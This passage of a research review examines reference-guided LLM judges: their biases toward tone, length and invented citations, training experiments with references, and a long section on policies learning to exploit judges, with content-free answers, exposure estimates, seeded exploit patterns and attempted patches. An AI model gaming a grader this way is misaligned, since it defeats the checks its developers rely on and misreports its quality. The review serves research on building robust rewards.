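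RefEval averages 6.8 points more than the basic prompt, the improvement Shi and colleagues emphasize. Their reference-free prompt, which tells the judge to check facts and prefer brief answers, accounts for 1.4 of those points, and the reference and the instructions for using it add the other 5.4. On the adversarial pairs, the reference-free instructions account for a larger share, 6.1 of the 13.2 points, and the reference and its instructions add the other 7.1.

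A reference and good instructions appear to reinforce each other. On the adversarial pairs, adding a reference with little guidance raises the score by 4.6 points, and improving the instructions without a reference raises it by 6.1. These gains sum to 10.7 points, but RefEval, which combines the two, gains 13.2. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ in several ways and RefEval's instructions refer to the reference, but it fits the idea that a judge needs instructions explaining what the reference is for.

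The choice of baseline can also exaggerate the benefit of a reference. On MT-Bench, RefEval scored 76.7%, which is 5.8 points above the reference-free prompt from Shi and colleagues (70.9%) but only 2.1 points above the basic prompt (74.6%). Shi's prompt includes a rule favoring brevity, which may be a poor fit for conversations where people want an explanation.

PRePair achieves most of RefEval's gain on the adversarial pairs without using a reference. The judge first lists the drawbacks of each answer separately, then compares the two. It scores 71.5%, 5 points higher than the LLMBar prompt with a GPT-4o reference. Many errors on these pairs may therefore come from not examining each answer closely enough, rather than from a lack of information. But PRePair's advantage over the basic prompt shrinks to 1.7 points on the five datasets combined, so it can't replace a reference in general.

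RefMatch scores within a point of RefEval on the adversarial pairs, although it does not have the judge decide which answer is better. In the largest group of these pairs, the failing answer responds to a different instruction, so a reference written for the right one makes the mismatch easy to spot. This benefit is real, but it may come from showing the judge what the question was rather than from reducing its preference for polished answers.

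Many training methods need a score for each answer, so Shi and colleagues also tested a pointwise version with ratings from 1 to 5. On the adversarial pairs, the open judges improved from 65.0% to 71.7%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 together from 84.0% to 87.1%. The version without a reference used the basic instructions, so these gains again include the effect of better instructions.

### References that the judge writes for itself

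In the LLMBar prompt, the judge's own answer worked as well on the adversarial pairs as an answer from GPT-4o. The judge's own answer raised accuracy by 5 points without adding any knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with premise 2.

In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with GPT-4 as both judge and reference writer. They propose response-adapted references, made by revising the answers under evaluation, and compare them with ordinary references that GPT-4 wrote from the instruction alone.

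| GPT-4 as judge | LLMBar | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a reference | 72.6% | 81.2% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy with its own answer as reference | 79.9% | 81.5% | 67.7% |
| Verdicts changed by swapping the order, without a reference | 17.9% | 10.3% | 20.0% |
| Verdicts changed by swapping the order, with its own answer as reference | 11.2% | 6.5% | 22.2% |

On LLMBar, GPT-4 was 7.3 points more accurate when it could see an answer it had written. It could already generate the information needed to judge many of these pairs correctly, but hadn't used it when comparing the two responses. This matches the arithmetic errors that Zheng and colleagues observed. Premise 2 should therefore be broadened to include references that supply content the judge can already generate but doesn't use, as well as content it lacks.

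The order-swap tests gave similar results on LLMBar and MT-Bench, where a reference cut the share of verdicts that changed with answer order by more than a third. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions that often allow many different answers, the share rose slightly and accuracy fell by 3.2 points. With a reference, a weaker judge, a version of Llama 3.1-8B that Zhang and colleagues had tuned for judging, changed fewer verdicts on all three datasets. On AlpacaFarm, its share fell from 61.1% to 34.1%. This judge's verdicts changed so often without a reference that almost any fixed point of comparison could have made them more consistent. The judge may simply have favored whichever answer looked more like the reference.

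### Judges that can assess the content

The averages from Shi and colleagues broadly support Premise 1, which implies that references help weak judges most. Compared with their reference-free prompt, RefEval added 9.5 points for Mistral-Nemo and 8.4 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.3 for Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse. But a small average gain can hide a weakness on adversarial pairs. Qwen-2.5-72B gained only 1.2 points across the five datasets, but its score on the adversarial pairs rose by 8.9 points, from 71.0% to 79.9%. Without a reference, it could judge most ordinary pairs but still fell for answers chosen to look good.

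The premise also implies that a judge that can recognize the right answer won't be swayed by style. Datta and Baitalik, in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested this with 5,120 short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The set included right and wrong answers in both assertive and hedged styles. In pointwise grading, the judge was 99.8% accurate, with no meaningful difference between the styles. When it compared two equally correct answers, it preferred the assertive one. An inability to recognize correct answers can't explain this preference, because the judge graded nearly all of them accurately. The more natural explanation is that a pairwise judge has to choose one answer, and it chooses based on style when the content gives it no reason to prefer either.

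Subramanian found much larger effects of tone in current frontier models. The test used CALM, a benchmark that changes an answer's tone or adds cues such as citations, ideally without changing its substance. Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning, picked the better answer in 89% of the original pairs. When the better answer was rewritten in an angry tone, the model kept its verdict only 9% of the time. The figure was 42% for a sad tone. The results barely changed when Subramanian used only the rewritten answers whose substance both GPT-5.6 and Opus considered unchanged.

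Most people would prefer not to receive an angry answer, so some of these reversals are reasonable judgments about helpfulness. Reversals caused by fake citations are harder to excuse, and adding an invented book reference to the worse answer changed 31% of Opus's verdicts. Making the worse answer longer changed only 3%. Length is therefore a much smaller problem for strong judges than it was for 2023 models, but tone and apparent authority still affect their verdicts a great deal.

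None of these CALM runs used a reference. Checking only whether the final answer matches a reference would probably remove most of the effect of tone. But a RefEval-style judge also considers how natural and helpful a response is, so it might still mark down the angry answer, which a developer might want.

### Generous and strict errors

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether a judge accepts too many answers or too few, so Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, had judges mark answers as correct or incorrect in three languages. They first examined how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared.

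Without a reference, the judges tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of their decisions in some settings, though that figure is not typical. A comparison with a sample of human annotations showed that the reversals were generally correct, rather than rejections of good answers that merely differed from the reference. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's decisions with and without references on a sample before relying on the judge without references.

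*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that, across 5,000 general chat prompts and 12 judges, scores given without a reference clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong when a judge sees them alone. In GRPO, this clustering would give a small style bonus more influence.

Judges that can't check an answer sometimes reject correct ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) evaluated judges on 4,530 answers to quantitative questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it couldn't verify statistics drawn from a body of research. Qwen3-14B, a far smaller model, rejected 16.6% when it had the key. Its chance-corrected agreement with the true labels was also higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.56 for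 Opus. A reference therefore reduces leniency and also protects correct answers that a judge couldn't otherwise verify.

Using a reference can also lead a judge to reject correct answers. In a test from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges with references graded 624 answers to factual questions. They accepted a wrong answer only 5 times but rejected a right one 66 times, mostly where the references were incomplete. This trade-off is often worthwhile in training, because a policy gains little from giving such a judge polished wrong answers, but the policy also loses reward for correct answers that the reference doesn't cover.

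### Requests without a right answer

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer or instructions that a response clearly follows or breaks. Subramanian did not run the reference method on LLMBar or MT-Bench because the agreement question needs a single checkable answer. Zhang and colleagues explain their LLMBar results in a similar way, saying that an instruction there has a single ideal response. Shi and colleagues left brainstorming and open questions out of one dataset, partly because judgments of them are more subjective, and kept only summary pairs on which all annotators agreed. These choices make the human verdicts more trustworthy, but they also remove many of the requests for which developers most need an LLM judge, such as essays and personal advice.

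*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares the two situations more directly. On 500 pairs with only one acceptable answer, fixed by the reference, seeing the reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) from 0.645 to 0.919. Background knowledge alone raised it to 0.852. Part of the reference's advantage came from text matching, since a correct answer repeated the reference. On summaries, where a reference is one of many acceptable texts, a judge with only the reference did no better than one with no evidence. Two good replies to someone considering a career change may have almost no sentences in common and recommend different things, so a judge can't identify the better one by looking for the reference in it.

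## What happens when models are trained on reference-guided scores

Premise 4 concerns what happens when a judge's scores become rewards. The most direct test is to train the same model twice, once with a judge that sees references and once with a judge that doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues did this with medical questions, and Shi and colleagues did it with general instructions. In both experiments, the model trained with references scored higher on benchmarks, by 2 to 8 points in the main runs. However, other language models graded those benchmarks, so the results are weaker evidence about the trained models' style than about their scores.

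### Medical questions

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, which favors answers that score above their group's average. The model wrote a group of 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The prompts came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. The researchers kept 1,000 conversations for testing and took about 3,500 training prompts from the rest.

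| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Scores from 1 to 10, no reference | 23.9% |
| Scores from 1 to 10, with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference raised the policy's score by 7.8 points, or about a third, though part of the gain may come from the more specific prompt. Imitating expert answers worked worst. Expert answers seem to have been more useful for grading the policy's own attempts than as text to copy, though imitation may also have scored poorly because an expert can answer well without covering every item on a HealthBench rubric.

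The researchers write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference, but their table shows almost no difference, with 32.0% for the rubric method and 31.7% for reference-guided scoring. In a separate experiment, six models wrote rubrics without references, and the resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, a range that includes the 31.7% from reference-guided scoring. Policies trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote from references scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another. The two experiments may have differed in some other way, but since scores for the same kind of rubric varied by 1.3 points, a gap of about a point shouldn't carry much weight. A fairer summary is that rubrics written without references worked about as well as scoring directly against a reference.

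Models trained with rubrics written from references scored 3.9 points higher on HealthBench than models trained with rubrics written without them, and 4.2 points higher than models trained on scores from a judge that was shown the reference. HealthBench may favor rubrics, though, because it scores answers with them, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. When the researchers trained on about 20,000 medical prompts from other sources, they described the advantage of rubrics over reference-guided scoring as small but consistent.

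They also compared rubrics with reference-free scores from 1 to 10 using different judges. Rubrics improved the policy's result by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with the 14-billion version, 0.8 with the 32-billion version and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The gain was largest with the weakest judge, as premise 1 implies, but the other gains don't follow judge size.

### General instructions

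Shi and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The judge ranked all the answers before DPO began, so the policy never received a score for anything it wrote during training. It therefore had fewer chances to learn what the judge overrates than it would have had under GRPO, which makes DPO a milder test of premise 4.

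DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions for about $40. Each model first learned to imitate these references. It then wrote five answers to each instruction and, acting as its own judge, compared all ten pairs. The best and worst of the five became a training pair for DPO. The judge used the RefEval prompt, which includes the reference, in one run and the reference-free prompt in another.

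Other runs replaced the judge with an automatic score, either ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference, or BERTScore, which compares the answer with the reference using a language model's numerical representations of their words. ArmoRM is a trained reward model that sees no reference. The researchers ran every experiment on two base models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had only learned from example responses.

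| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no imitation | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| Imitation of references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
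| Imitation, then DPO with reference-free self-judging | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO with reference-guided self-judging | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Reference-guided judging beat reference-free judging in all four comparisons, by 5.6, 4.9, 4.9 and 2.3 points. The last difference is smaller than the uncertainty on an Arena-Hard score, which is a little over 2 points either way. Most of the improvement from DPO did not require the judge to see a reference. DPO with reference-guided self-judging added 16.5 to 21.2 points to the score of the model that had imitated the references, and only 13% to 30% of that gain came from showing the judge the references.

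Unlike in the medical experiment, imitation was very effective here, doubling Llama's AlpacaEval score and more than tripling Qwen's. The "reference-free" judge had also been trained to imitate the references, so the comparison measures the added value of seeing the reference while judging.

The reward model ArmoRM did about as well as the reference-guided judge on Llama and slightly worse on Qwen, so a developer who already has a good reward model may gain little from references. But reward models like ArmoRM need many preference labels from people or other models, while the reference-guided judge got similar results with 60,000 references from a stronger model.

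### Weaker references and creative tasks

To find out whether the method depends on a very strong reference writer, Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini.

| Training on Llama | AlpacaEval, DeepSeek-V3 references | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini references | Arena-Hard, DeepSeek-V3 references | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
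| Reference-free judging | 67.5 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| Reference-guided judging | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

Reference-guided judging still did better than reference-free judging, but the size of the advantage differed between the two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, it shrank from 5.6 points to 1.8, as one would expect if worse references are less useful. On Arena-Hard, it grew from 4.9 to 16.6. That growth comes almost entirely from the reference-free run, which gained 13.9 points over imitation on AlpacaEval but only 1.0 on Arena-Hard. It would be strange if weaker references helped a judge three times as much, and repeating the reference-free run would help check this. Until then, the safer conclusion is that weaker references do not cancel the benefit.

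The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the benchmark instructions into four types. References helped substantially with coding and mathematics for both models. On creative tasks, the benefit was still large for Llama but smaller for Qwen. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference well is harder on open-ended tasks and requires more training of the kind Llama had already received. Another possibility is that the Qwen judge followed the reference too literally and scored stories that resembled it above better ones that didn't.

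If coding and mathematics explained most of the benefit, the benefit should be larger on Arena-Hard, where they make up more of the questions. With the DeepSeek-V3 references, it was smaller there for both models. This is only weak evidence against the breakdown, because the two benchmarks use different judges and questions.

### Word overlap as a reward

ROUGE and BERTScore were clearly worse than either kind of self-judging on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard they brought Llama within two points of reference-free judging. It is surprising that counting shared words works at all as a reward for open-ended answers. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that it can work nearly as well as a reward model. They trained three models with GRPO and used BLEU as the reward:

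BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), for n = 1 to 4.

Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and wₙ is a weight. BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. If the answer has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. Padding lowers pₙ because the added words match nothing, and cutting the answer below the reference's length lowers BP. A policy therefore can't keep raising its BLEU score by writing more, which would work with a judge that favors long answers.

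People preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of 889 pairs of chatbot answers, when BLEU was computed against five references from language models. They preferred the longer answer in 65.1% of the pairs. Training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward raised its average score on four chat benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, while training it with a reward model raised the average to 45.9. Random rewards gave 35.3, so the improvement did not come from GRPO alone.

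Plain imitation caught up with BLEU when the researchers gave it as many training steps. It reached 45.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, and it scored 3.9 points above BLEU on one of the other two models and 0.1 below on the other. The experiment shows that word overlap is a usable reward, but not that models learn more from a reference this way than by imitating it. This may explain why ROUGE and BERTScore added less for Shi and colleagues, whose models had already learned to imitate the same references.

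BLEU also depends heavily on the reference's length and wording. The Qwen policy averaged 34.6, barely above its starting point, when trained with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to be very long. It averaged 45.3 when trained on the same amount of data with references from the original dataset, nearly half of which were written by people.

### What a higher benchmark score proves

In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's. Shi and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. On HealthBench, a model checks each answer against the physicians' criteria. A test judge may reward the same surface features as the training judge, such as headings, confident claims or thorough-looking lists. A policy that has learned to produce them will then score higher on the test without being more useful.

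Shi and colleagues report AlpacaEval's length-controlled score, which adjusts for length but not for tone or formatting. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that training can amplify even small scoring biases, but it too tests its trained models on benchmarks that use rubrics.

This problem could distort the comparison between training with and without references in either direction. If reference-free training produces more polished answers and the test judge gives polished answers higher scores, the reference-free policy's score is inflated, and the true benefit of the reference is larger than reported. If the reference-guided policy has instead picked up the layout of DeepSeek-V3's answers and the test judge gives that layout higher scores, the reported benefit is too large.

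Tests with a checkable answer avoid this problem. Gunjal and colleagues also tested policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where only the chosen option counts. Training on rubrics improved the score by up to 7% relative to reference-free scoring, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Polished writing can't raise a GPQA-Diamond score, so the policies did improve in substance. But the difference between 7% and 31% doesn't measure how much of the HealthBench gain came from style, because the two tests require different abilities and the training signal was a rubric rather than the reference.

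To find out whether a policy relies less on style, researchers would need to compare its answers to the same prompts before and after training. They would record length, the use of headings, bullets and bold type, and stock phrases. Specialists who don't know which model wrote which answer would rate the content. The same measurements on a policy trained without references would show how much of any difference comes from the reference. Gunjal and Shi base their main comparisons on benchmark scores, but a few other studies report some of these measurements.

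### Length after training

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) measured length most carefully in *How2Everything*. They collected 351,000 sets of instructions from web pages, on tasks from glazing nuts to selling a share in an apartment, and used them as references. The policy had to write a procedure with the same number of steps as the reference, each a single concise sentence. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on GPT-5's verdicts then checked the procedure against the reference for critical failures, meaning mistakes or omissions serious enough to prevent the user from reaching the goal. One procedure for selling the apartment share failed because it left out the 30 days that co-owners have to respond.

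In preliminary GRPO runs, answers grew to 1.34 and 1.53 times the length of the reference, even though the judge always had a reference and was asked nothing about presentation. The researchers then added a reward for staying near the reference's length. This reward is 1 when r, the answer's length divided by the reference's, is between 0.8 and 1.2, and exp(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2)/0.8) otherwise. An answer 53% longer than the reference gets about 0.13.

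| Policy | Score before training | After, no length reward | After, with length reward | Length relative to reference, without and with the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 54.4 | 43.5 | 1.34 and 1.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 67.0 | 48.6 | 1.53 and 1.00 |

Without length control, the policies appeared to improve by 24.1 and 28.5 points. Keeping the length fixed removed 45% of the first gain and 65% of the second. Much of the apparent improvement was probably due to length, since the researchers also found that rewording a procedure to be more verbose could raise its score even when they tried to add no information. Some of the lost gain may still have been real, because a longer step can include a temperature or a waiting time that the user needs, and the judge counts severe vagueness as a failure.

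Training also improved the length-controlled policies according to two outside judges. The two Qwen policies gained 9.2 and 8.8 points with GPT-5 as the judge and 9.2 and 8.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 13.2 and 10.1 with the training judge. A second judge is good for detecting exploits that work on only one model, but less useful for detecting a bias that judges share. GPT-5 was also hardly an independent check, since the training judge had learned from it. The researchers did not have the outside judges rescore the longer answers, which would have tested whether those judges rewarded length as much as the training judge did.

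Training can also make answers too short. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes early runs in which the reward depended only on whether the source material supported the answer's statements. Answers became much shorter within a few steps, because shorter answers contain fewer unsupported statements. A drop in length after training therefore doesn't prove that the content improved.

### Formatting and blind ratings

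For formatting, the best evidence comes from *BLEUBERI*, where Chang and colleagues counted how many answers contained Markdown after each kind of training.

| Policy and training | Average length in tokens | Answers with Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 554 | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU | 686 | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 947 | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 764 | 90.9% |
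| Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU | 578 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 675 | 42.4% |

Policies trained on the reference-free reward model used Markdown much more often than those trained on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference, as expected if references restrain formatting. Length showed no consistent difference, since the BLEU policy wrote more than the reward-model policy on Qwen and less on Llama. The table has no figures from before training, and BLEU isn't an LLM judge, so the result may not carry over to reference-guided grading.

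Scoring against a reference did not prevent every new habit. After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3-billion-parameter version began 51.6% that way. Fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency already present in the Qwen models. One extra word barely lowers a BLEU score, so the reward did little to discourage it.

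Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and reward-model policies without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU policy's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%, preferring the reward-model policy's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The two annotators agreed only moderately when both had a preference. Their ratings suggest that neither policy was far ahead, but don't measure whether either improved on the model it started from.

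Blind raters need preparation, because polished writing misleads people too. In early trials for *How2Everything*, many annotators overlooked indisputable failures in procedures that read smoothly, while others marked any departure from the reference as critical. After Chang and colleagues improved the training materials, selected the annotators with a test and simplified the measure, agreement between annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

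*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) keeps training a judge alongside the policy to tell real reference texts from the policy's. The policy's reward is the probability the judge gives to its text being a reference. If the policy overuses some surface feature, the judge can learn to treat that feature as a sign of a fake. In a test on applications for research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the policy fooled both human experts and LLM judges more successfully than strong frontier models did. Fooling experts is better evidence than an LLM judge's score alone, but a grant application can look real without proposing good research.

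### References in a commercial reward model

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes how the company used references in a general-purpose reward model. The training data included 25,000 prompts that simple rules couldn't grade. When a prompt had a known answer, an LLM judge rated how well the response agreed with it on a five-grade scale. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, MiniMax collected answers from several models and chose one as the reference through a tournament. The judge then scored the policy's answer −1 if it was worse than the reference, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better.

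In this scheme, matching the reference earns only 0, so the policy has a reason to beat it. If the judge favors longer answers, one way to do that is to write more than the reference. MiniMax found that its judges preferred longer outputs to shorter ones that may have been better. It tried training the judge on answers of many lengths, adding examples designed to expose the judge's weaknesses, and changing the judge's architecture. These fixes often looked adequate beforehand but failed to prevent length bias once policy training began.

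MiniMax therefore tracked length throughout training, even though its open-ended prompts had references. When answers grew longer without more success on the tasks, it recalibrated the judge, and it also limited the effect of extreme scores on the policy. The report gives no figures for length and doesn't separate the open-ended prompts from those with known answers, so the references may have reduced the bias toward longer answers without removing it.

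## What a policy can still exploit when the judge has a reference

MiniMax's fixes for length bias looked adequate until training began. This is a common pattern, because a judge grades different answers in training than in a test. A test measures the judge's average accuracy on a fixed set of answers, mostly honest attempts. In training, the policy supplies the answers, and each time the judge wrongly accepts one, training makes similar answers more likely. The judge then grades more and more answers of the kind it misjudges.

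Suppose a judge always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and one in a thousand test answers is of that kind. Fixing the flaw would raise the judge's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But if the policy solves one training problem in six, an answer of that kind earns six times the average reward of a real attempt to solve the problem.

A reference can stop a policy from learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma-3-12B both wrote and judged answers to grade-school mathematics problems, without a reference. In three of five runs, the judge came to accept more and more wrong answers. A second judge, Qwen3-4B, then graded the wrong answers from two of those runs. It accepted 62% and 64% of them when it only read them, but 0.5% and 1% when it first had to commit to its own solution. Basing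 the reward on a judge that first commits to its own solution prevented the problem in all three runs that used it. That solution served as the reference, which is enough for problems this easy.

Other gaps remain, and some judges accept answers without any content even with the reference in view.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with known answers. A program compared each response with the known answer, and an LLM judge rechecked the responses the program had rejected, to catch correct answers in unusual formats. The researchers tried a small off-the-shelf reasoning model as the judge, and then the same model fine-tuned on examples of grading.

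| | Off-the-shelf judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted answers that were correct | 68% | 73% |
| Share of correct answers accepted | 49% | 62% |
| Policy's best average on mathematics benchmarks | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Late in training | stable | collapse |

The fine-tuned judge was better on both measures of static accuracy, but the policy trained with it barely beat the one trained with the program alone, which reached 55.0. After about 450 training iterations, the policy switched to answers without content. The reward suddenly rose, while GPT-4o's grades for the same responses diverged from it and later fell steeply.

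The off-the-shelf judge had similar flaws. When the researchers tested it on six kinds of such answers, it accepted between 5% and 26% of them, but the policy never exploited these flaws. In a later experiment, Huang and colleagues trained against a third judge, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. These models are old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The experiment showed that a judge can improve on a test set yet become a worse reward, but not why the policy exploited the flaws of only one judge.

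### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the right kind of answer and the judge accepts it. They combine the two conditions in a quantity called exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR.

N is the number of answers the policy generates in each training step, p is the share of them that fit a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step at the start of training.

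In one of their runs, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. One pattern made up 2.13% of its answers before training, and the judge accepted that pattern 61% of the time, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3. The judge accepted a second pattern 90% of the time, but it made up only 0.59% of answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. The first pattern was therefore the greater danger as measured by exposure, even though the second had the higher false-positive rate. The policy was predicted to start exploiting the first pattern around step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153, and it did so at step 60.

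The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, each of which compared the answer with a reference. The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on problems with integer answers. The researchers tracked 14 patterns without mathematical content. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of evaluation answers that fit it and that the judge wrongly accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

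Without seeding, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted all of them would start with an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns in 33 of the runs. Before each of these runs, they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns, each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The other three runs were unseeded controls.

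The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest frequency in the policy's answers in 2. Low judge accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than guessing at predicting which patterns the policy would exploit.

None of the unseeded controls showed exploitation within 300 steps, and no pattern spread rapidly from an exposure below 1.92. The results are therefore good evidence about which flaw a policy finds first, but not about how often policies find flaws in practice. In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. Six further runs used only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and exposure again predicted the first exploited pattern every time. Seeding isn't always necessary,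 since the larger policy of Huang and colleagues found its exploit without it in a longer run.

### Why hard prompts are more dangerous

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts before training, and not on problems it had solved five to seven times.

GRPO's comparison within a group probably explains much of this. The version used here divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, an accepted answer has an advantage of

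√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. A wrongly accepted answer therefore affected the policy more than twice as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one. The simpler rule in *Olmo 3*, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would leave a similar ratio. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

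A reference should help most on questions that the policy usually gets wrong and the judge can't answer alone, but those are also the questions where the judge's remaining mistakes influence training most.

### Audits, patches and newer judges

An audit based on exposure takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from the policy for each set of problems, about 5% of what the policy writes in one training run, and measured how often the judge accepted each pattern. The audit covers only the start of training and only patterns someone has thought to look for. In several runs, a second pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the first.

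Blocking one pattern at a time achieved little. In two runs, the researchers added a rule to reject the pattern the judge accepted most readily, but the policy was already exploiting a different pattern and continued to do so. In two more, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited, and it moved to another with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Choosing a better judge worked well for these flaws. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted one pattern on 1.5% of problems and another on 0.4%, and never accepted the others. The researchers did not train against it because no pattern could reach an exposure of even 0.17. But a newer judge is not always safer, since Qwen3.6-35B, also released in 2026, accepted one pattern on 85% of problems, though it rejected nearly everything else. A specialized judge with only half a billion parameters accepted no pattern on more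 than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

### Errors about facts and errors about form

Developers can screen for answers without content, but a judge's mild preference for longer answers is harder to notice and can spread further. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used a range of judges and answer keys to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say they didn't know. They then checked which grading errors affected answers to new questions.

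Judges favored their own policies' wrong answers mainly on training questions, where a judge rewarded them 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, where a policy can't reuse a specific error such as a wrong date, the difference was 3 points. Preferences about form did carry over, since a policy can make any answer longer. When the grader rewarded long answers, the policy also wrote longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs.

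In the two-weight model, a reference mainly raises the weight on content (a). If the weight on style (b) stays the same, the judge still makes the kind of error that spreads most easily.

The reference did prevent one error that otherwise spread. Strict judges without references marked down correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. When trained with one such judge, the two policies refused to name 82% and 98% of the former capitals they had named correctly before training. When trained with a judge that saw the reference, they refused none. These results come from short factual answers, and a penalty kept the policies close to their starting point. Without the penalty, far more of their answers to new questions changed.

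### Criteria that reward inclusion

On open-ended tasks, a policy can also exploit what the criteria leave out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics a model had generated from reference answers. The judge was given the rubric but not the reference. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

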